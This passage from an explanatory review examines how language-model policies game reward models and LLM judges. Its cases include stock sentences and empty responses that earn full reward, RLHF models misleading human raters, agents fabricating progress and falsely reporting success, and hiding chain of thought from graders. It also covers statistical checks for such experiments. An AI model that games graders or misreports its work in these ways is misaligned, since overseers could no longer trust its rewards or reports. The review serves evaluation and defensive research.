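For the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to answer every problem with the same stock sentence, which said that it would solve the problem.

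Qwen provides the better evidence that passing fixed tests doesn't guarantee good results in training, because the same model was tested at all three levels. Its scores were robust to changes of style and to optimised text, but it then gave full marks to a policy that had stopped doing mathematics. None of the prepared edits could have revealed this, since they all started from a complete solution. Training failed because the score was the whole objective, though it may have been accurate as a measure of the absence of errors. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, so it should score highly on such a measure.

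The choice of problems probably made the failure more extreme. A policy that can solve almost none of them has little to gain from honest attempts, as in the first row of the earlier example. Repeating the training on problems the policy can solve a fifth of the time would show how much the result depends on difficulty.

### Is 43% of the gain style?

Tiwari and colleagues also tried to find out how much of the Skywork policy's higher reward came from style. They took its solutions to problems from the following year's competition, AIME 2025, and rephrased them with the meaning intended to stay the same. The average rewards were:

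| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The paper attributes the part removed to style and the remaining 57% to content.

It reports no rephrasing of the base policy's solutions, however. Rephrasing may lower the reward of any solution from these two models, for instance by making the steps less like those that the reward model saw in training. A placebo rewrite would measure that loss. If B and T are the average rewards of the base and trained policies, and B′ and T′ are the averages after rephrasing, then

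reported style share = (T − T′) / (T − B),

style share with the control = [(T − T′) − (B − B′)] / (T − B).

B′ is missing, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed effect of rephrasing on the base policy's reward | Style share of the gain |
|---|---|
| +0.05 | 55% |
| none | 43% |
| −0.05 | 30% |
| −0.10 | 17% |

Rephrasing changed Skywork's rewards by only −0.02 in the fixed tests, which would put the share at 38%. But those tests used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, while the training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model may react more strongly to rephrasing on any text, so it might have failed the fixed tests too. The Skywork results therefore don't show that a reward model can ignore style in fixed tests and reward it in training.

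Even with B′, the subtraction would assume that rephrasing lowers reward by the same number of points whatever the starting level. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's reward by 26%. If the base policy also lost 26%, its average would fall by 0.065, and the subtraction would put the style share at 26%. But the trained policy's reward would be 2.6 times the base policy's both before and after rephrasing, which is little evidence that training had found a special style.

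The division into style and content also assumes that the rewriter neither dropped steps nor fixed mistakes. The gain that survives rephrasing may not reflect good content, since a rephrased solution can keep the original's length, number of steps and elaborate look, which the policy could have learned because they score well. Accuracy on the training problems stayed below 4%, so most of the surviving 0.226 can't come from correct answers unless the policy did far better on the 2025 problems. The true contribution of presentation could be well below or well above 43%.

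Tiwari and colleagues could settle part of this by rephrasing the base policy's solutions with the same model and instructions, and by having experts mark both sets of solutions before and after rephrasing. The divergence between reward and accuracy doesn't depend on these corrections.

### Responses with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found a blind spot through a failed training run. Their policy answered reasoning questions, and Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference answer to decide the reward. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was producing only generic phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, and the judge kept passing them.

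They then made a fixed test from this discovery, using ten responses with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a short introductory phrase. None of them answers anything, so every pass is a false positive. They gave these responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions, always with the reference answer. The table compares the results with the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference:

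| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses passed, average | Empty responses passed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but Qwen passed more than four times as many empty responses. Benchmark accuracy alone would have given no reason to avoid Qwen as a training judge. The worst cases matter more than the averages because a policy can exploit a judge with only one response that works. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 passed less than 1% of the empty responses on one set of general questions, but it passed one of the same responses on 57.7% of the problems in a high-school mathematics set.

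The usual remedies were unreliable. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 13% to 40%. Within the Qwen family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had few false positives and agreed well with GPT-4o, while the larger ones were easier to mislead. Removing the question from the judge's input, the edit that earlier experiments used to test whether reward models need it, cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on school word problems from 88% to zero. One possible explanation is that a large judge solves the question itself, sees that its own answer matches the reference, and passes the response without properly comparing it with the reference.

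Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 truncated solutions marked as wrong. The smaller of these judges passed only 0.1% of the empty responses and scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, so it did not become more robust by failing everything. It also rejected empty phrases that were absent from its training data. These tests again used prepared responses, so they show that the judge has overcome one weakness, but only another training run could show whether a policy would find a different one. OpenAI researchers similarly report in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, agents found more complex ways of cheating that were harder to detect.

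### When the judges are people

Human evaluators have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from preferences supplies the reward. People then had a few minutes to decide whether each model's answers were correct. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming tasks.

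If half the answers are right both before and after training, a rise of 24 points in the false positive rate makes the model look 12 points more successful. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, so this is closer to ordinary training than an experiment in which a rewriter is told to embellish. But the wrong answers also changed, so the rise isn't the kind of manipulation effect that trace rewriting measures. Some wrong answers may contain subtler mistakes, and others may defend an old mistake more persuasively. Showing evaluators the old wrong answer with the new explanation, where the explanation can be made to fit, would help separate these two effects.

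### Hiding the reasoning from graders

One response is to hide the reasoning from the judge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or *chain of thought*. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade systems that monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

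If the reward depended on the chain of thought, a model could increase its reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts while behaving just as badly. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes that direct incentive. In the earlier notation, the grader's score becomes S(x, a) instead of S(x, r, a), so rewriting only the reasoning has zero manipulation effect by construction.

A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, provided its verdict doesn't feed into the reward. Access to the reasoning improved detection on one set of agent runs cited in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), where judges with a false positive rate of 5% caught 62% of the cheating when they could read the reasoning and 44% when they could not. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour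 from a model's reasoning and actions.

Developers have found it difficult to keep reasoning hidden from graders. OpenAI accidentally exposed it to them during some reinforcement learning for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that this did not damage monitoring, and mostly agrees with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar problem at Anthropic. A technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

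Hiding the reasoning, even when it works, protects only one part of the response. The grader still reads the final answer or the agent's closing message, and a policy can learn to make those persuasive. Advani's customer-service agents falsely reported success in their closing messages. The empty phrases that Zhao and colleagues found were complete responses, so a grader that saw only final responses would still have received them. Because one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, training it to produce convincing answers may also change its reasoning indirectly.

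Developers who train on a process reward model that scores the chain of thought can't follow this guideline. They need another check during training, such as regularly comparing the rewards with answers that a program has verified. In the experiments on AIME problems, that comparison exposed the failure within the first 100 steps for Qwen, although progress looked perfect from the reward alone.

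## Which errors of labelling, sampling and statistics can mimic manipulation?

A judge may change its verdict when it sees the same unedited failed run twice. If an experimenter rewrites the reasoning between the two verdicts, a change that would have happened anyway will look like manipulation. Wrong labels, selective filtering and repeated use of the same tasks can also create a false effect or hide a real one.

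### Verdict noise

The flip rate covers only the failed runs that the judge failed the first time, which makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose half of the failed runs have no chance of passing, and the other half have a 50% chance each time the judge reads them. Of 100 runs, the judge passes 25 and fails 75. On a second reading of the same text, it passes on average 12.5 of those 75, a flip rate of 16.7%. It also fails 12.5 of the 25 it had passed, so its false positive rate is still 25%. If q is a run's chance of passing, noise alone produces a flip rate of

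average of q(1 − q) ÷ average of (1 − q).

The manipulation effect M₀ doesn't have this bias, because it compares pass rates over all the failed runs. Noise only makes it less precise. To find out how much of a flip rate is noise, the experimenter has to rerun the judge on the unedited items and count the changes in both directions. Response caching must be off, because reused responses would make the judge appear perfectly stable.

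A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges at this setting ten times each on the same chatbot answers. Flip rates ranged from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the benchmark Arena-Hard, to 9.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate on Arena-Hard was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, so all its flips came from about 12% of the comparisons. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, and the study didn't isolate the causes.

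The items with unstable verdicts are mostly close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a judge that outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes on one dataset, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and the average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with SAGE, their consistency test, when they swapped the order of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from models of differing ability, and on 25.0% when one model had written all the answers. Embellishment also flips close calls most easily, so noise and manipulation tend to affect the same items.

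In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, at the models' default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. But the order of the answers varied at random between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from the judges favouring one position. The 13.6% figure also differs from a rerun flip rate, which measures how often two runs disagree. If 20% of a judge's verdicts on a pair go against the majority and there are no ties, two runs disagree 32% of the time.

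Unreadable verdicts can cause a similar problem. In a pilot where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its verdict in free text, Ayyagari's program failed to extract about 24% of the verdicts. If a program counts unreadable verdicts as fails, an edit that affects only how the judge formats its reply will change the pass rate. Experimenters should report the number of missing verdicts before and after the edit.

### Two-way changes in the GPT-4o results

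The earlier calculation from GPT-4o's flip rates showed that its verdicts changed in both directions under fabricated progress. The table below gives those changes as shares of the initial verdicts. *Gaming the Judge* does not report the first and third columns of numbers. They are calculated from the published figures, assuming that the experimenters calculated the flip rate over true failures only.

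| What GPT-4o saw | False positive rate before | Initial fails that became passes | Initial passes that became fails | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 29.1% | 41.8% | about 8% | +27.3 points |
| Captions | 23.1% | 32.7% | about 33% | +17.5 points |

The original false positive rate is each net change divided by the published relative increase (93.8% with screenshots and 75.8% with captions). With captions, the judge reversed a third of its original passes.

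If noise flips equally many verdicts in each direction, it caused at least 30% of the new passes with captions and at least about 8% of those with screenshots. The true shares could be higher because embellishment probably also stopped noise from turning some passes into fails.

Rerunning the judge on identical text might not reproduce all of this noise. The paper's plots use greedy decoding (temperature zero) as the baseline for single verdicts. If the main verdicts came from the same setting, randomness between runs seems unlikely to reverse a third of the passes. But any rewording may change a close verdict in either direction. In Yagubyan's study, rephrasing the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The experiment therefore needs a placebo rewrite of each trace as well as a rerun.

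### Failures that were really successes

If a rewrite leads the judge to pass a run that succeeded but has the label "failure", the experiment counts a correction as manipulation. If e is the share of labelled failures that are really successes, then

measured effect = (1 − e) × M₀ + e × M₁.

Suppose 36 of the roughly 360 failures in *Gaming the Judge* were really successes. GPT-4o passed 92% of successes with their original traces. If it passed the same share of the mislabelled ones, it passed 33 of them before the traces were rewritten, so rewriting could add only 3 more, or 0.8 points of the 27.3-point effect. Those 33 would also have inflated the original false positive rate, making the relative increase look smaller than it was.

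The error matters more if the labeller and the judge overlook the same successes. In the worst case, GPT-4o marked all 36 as failures at first and as successes after the rewrite, which would add 10 points. That is too little to explain the effect of fabricated progress, but it could explain the entire 5-to-10-point effect of confident wording.

One person labelled 50 tasks to check GPT-5's labels, and the two agreed on every one. However, the same table implies that only 2 or 4 of those tasks belonged to the target class. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 found every member of the class at a precision of 1 in 7, and without it, half of them at a precision of 1 in 18. If the class had n members, the two versions flagged 7n and 9n tasks, where n must be even for exactly half to be found and 9n cannot exceed 50.

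If those few were successes, GPT-5 labelled 46 or 48 failures without a mistake, but its error rate on failures could still be as high as about 6%. If they were failures, the check included only 2 or 4 of the failure labels that matter here. Neither case resembles the full dataset, in which about 55% of the runs succeeded.

A better audit would sample runs from every combination of label and verdict, with extra runs whose verdicts flipped in either direction. Two people would label each run from the actions and screenshots, without seeing the agent's reasoning or knowing how the verdict had changed. Checking only the flips to a pass would find only the label errors that exaggerate the effect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, the auditors would need to check about 300 random labels and find no errors. An easier first step would be to repeat the analysis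 on the 300 trajectories whose labels came from an existing benchmark.

Human labels are noisy too. Feng and colleagues showed the same pairs of answers in opposite orders to different people, who contradicted each other on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones.

### When error correction makes things worse

Human labels can also correct a judged success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's error rates on a labelled calibration set and then use

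estimated success rate = (judged success rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The confidence interval allows for sampling error in both the test set and the calibration set. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. The correction remains valid if the share of correct responses changes, but it assumes the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

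Embellishment violates that assumption. Suppose two agents each succeed on 30% of tasks, and one of them fabricates progress. The judge is GPT-4o with its published error rates, and its true positive rate stays at 92%:

| Agent | True success | Judged success | After correction with ordinary error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 48% | 30% |
| Fabricates progress | 30% | 67% | 61% |

The correction widens a false lead of 19 points to 31, because it divides the difference by TPR − FPR, which is 0.62 here.

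A judge can rank a less accurate model first without being manipulated, so a false lead on a leaderboard is not enough to show manipulation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. This happened because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

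Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether it differs between them. Calibrating on each model separately with PPI++, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, restored the correct sign but overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. In a trace-rewriting experiment, separate calibration needs no new labels because each run keeps its outcome label after the edit.

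### Filters and shared model families

Many experimenters use a language model to discard rewrites that changed the meaning. Suppose 10 of 100 embellished solutions also repair the error they were supposed to keep, and the filter removes 6 of them. Of the 94 solutions that remain, 4 are now correct. If the judge rightly passes these 4 after failing the originals, they add about 4 percentage points to the apparent manipulation rate. Rewriting only an agent's commentary avoids this problem because the actions stay the same.

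Checking only surprising results can introduce another bias. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write their edits and to check them, then manually inspected the pairs whose reward had changed by more than 0.5. The manual check could catch faulty edits only if they changed the reward a lot. A paraphrase that accidentally broke the maths would stay in the data if the reward model missed the error, and would count as evidence that the model ignores style. Similarly, corrupted solutions got the extra check if their reward fell sharply, but not if it barely moved. Both biases favour the paper's conclusion that these reward models ignore style but often miss bad logic. Inspecting a random sample without knowing the rewards would avoid them.

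A filter from the same model family as the judge may keep the rewrites that the judge is likely to misread. In *Gaming the Judge*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the manipulated traces and was also one of the nine judges, and GPT-5 labelled runs that GPT-5-mini judged. GPT-5-mini's low false positive rate of 7.8% may partly reflect its agreement with GPT-5. Testing several rewriters with several judges would help show whether manipulation has a different effect when the rewriter and judge are related. It would also help separate the effect of a strategy from that of one model's wording.

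Rewrites can also look unnatural. All five strategies required every thought to end with the same formula announcing the next action. If some original traces lacked that formula, part of the measured effect may come from adding it. Comparing the strategies with each other removes any effect they share. Fabricated progress had a much larger average effect than careful-sounding reasoning, so the formula can't explain most of that larger effect unless the careful tone itself lowered the pass rate.

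### Floors, ceilings and incompatible scales

A judge that already passes 42% of failures can't pass more than another 58%, and a strict judge may hardly move because few failures are near its threshold. Comparing changes in percentage points can therefore give a misleading ranking. The last column below converts each change under fabricated progress to the z scale from signal detection theory, on the assumption of bell-shaped evidence:

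| Judge | False positive rate before | Rise | Shift in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27.3 points | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 0.28 |

o4-mini's verdicts shifted more than Claude's on the z scale, but its strict threshold hid part of the effect, so the rise in points was the same for both.

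Marks on a scale also have a ceiling. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks in Ayyagari's experiment averaged 9.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, so no edit could have raised the average by more than 0.42.

A point may also mean different things in different reward models. Tiwari and colleagues warn that rewards from Skywork and Qwen are not directly comparable, because the two models learned to estimate different things. A fall of 0.20 with Skywork isn't necessarily a smaller effect than a fall of 0.32 with Qwen. Dividing each change by the spread of that model's rewards on ordinary solutions makes the changes easier to compare. Another option, which doesn't depend on the units, is to count how often an edited wrong solution overtakes a correct one.

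### Statistics for paired verdicts

Both versions of a run get a verdict, so the analysis should keep them paired. McNemar's test uses only the runs whose verdict changed. If b runs go from fail to pass and c go from pass to fail,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose a judge grades 300 failed runs before and after an edit, and 40 verdicts change from fail to pass while 15 change from pass to fail. Passes rise by a net 25, or 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 13.1 points. The paired test gives χ² = 625 / 55 = 11.4, and a value at least this large would occur about once in 1,300 experiments if the edit had no net effect. Ignoring the pairing would make the test less sensitive. If 60 runs passed before the edit and 85 after it, comparing the two totals as separate samples gives a χ² of only 5.7.

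Noise doesn't invalidate McNemar's test, because on average it produces equal numbers of changes in each direction. For GPT-4o, the back-calculated numbers of changes in the two directions are about 107 and 8 with screenshots, and 91 and 28 with captions. These give χ² values of about 85 and 33, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either effect. But a significant result shows only that the rewritten text gets more passes than the original. Showing that the intended feature is responsible requires comparing the real rewrite with the placebo.

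The test also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 failures come from three agents attempting each of 100 tasks, and the changes in verdict within a task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. That halves χ² to 5.7 and raises the p-value from 0.0008 to 0.017.

The usual correction is a *clustered bootstrap*. The analyst draws 100 tasks at random with replacement, keeps every run of each chosen task along with both verdicts on that run, and recalculates the net change. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The 800 trajectories in *Gaming the Judge* cover 659 tasks, so the correction there is probably small. Ayyagari resamples repeated runs as well as prompts, so the interval also includes the judge's own noise.

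Running the judge repeatedly on the same tasks can't make up for having too few tasks. In the adversarial test by Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen's average reward for flawed solutions, before anyone added text to them, was 0.658 for eight solutions from one year's competition and 0.287 for eight from the next. That difference is nearly nine times the largest change that the added text caused on the second set, so eight solutions are too few to reliably estimate the average reward for flawed solutions in general.

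An experiment with nine judges and five strategies makes 45 comparisons. Even if no rewrite had any effect, two or three comparisons would be significant at the 5% level on average. A Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 45, lowering the p-value threshold to about 0.0011. The example above would pass with 300 independent runs but fail with 100 tasks and three correlated runs of each. The largest of many measured effects is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is probably the largest partly by chance. Analysts can avoid this bias by choosing the most effective strategy on half of the tasks and measuring its effect on the other half.

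### Newer judges, other domains and unseen strategies

A result that survives all these checks still applies only to the judges tested. Even if judges were random draws from one population, a tenth judge would have a 20% chance of falling outside the range of the first nine. That figure is optimistic, because newer judges are not drawn from the same population as those of 2024 and 2025. Noise also has to be measured for each judge, since Ayyagari found that flip rates differed roughly 40-fold across four judges on the same platform. That study had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform before it could do so. Saving every verdict, not only the totals, lets others reanalyse a judge's results after the judge is no longer available.

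*Gaming the Judge* studied web agents that can't alter the evidence, so its results could either overstate or understate the problem in coding. A coding agent may be able to edit the tests or log files that a judge consults, and an experiment that holds those files fixed would miss this kind of manipulation. But a judge that can run the code can check claims in a way that a judge of screenshots can't.

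The largest real effect among the five strategies is only a lower bound on the worst case, because training can uncover others. It also doesn't estimate typical behaviour, because few agents embellish every thought. The most informative test of a defence uses strategies that its designers never saw. For example, a warning about false progress claims should be tested against invented website faults and redefined goals before anyone relies on it.
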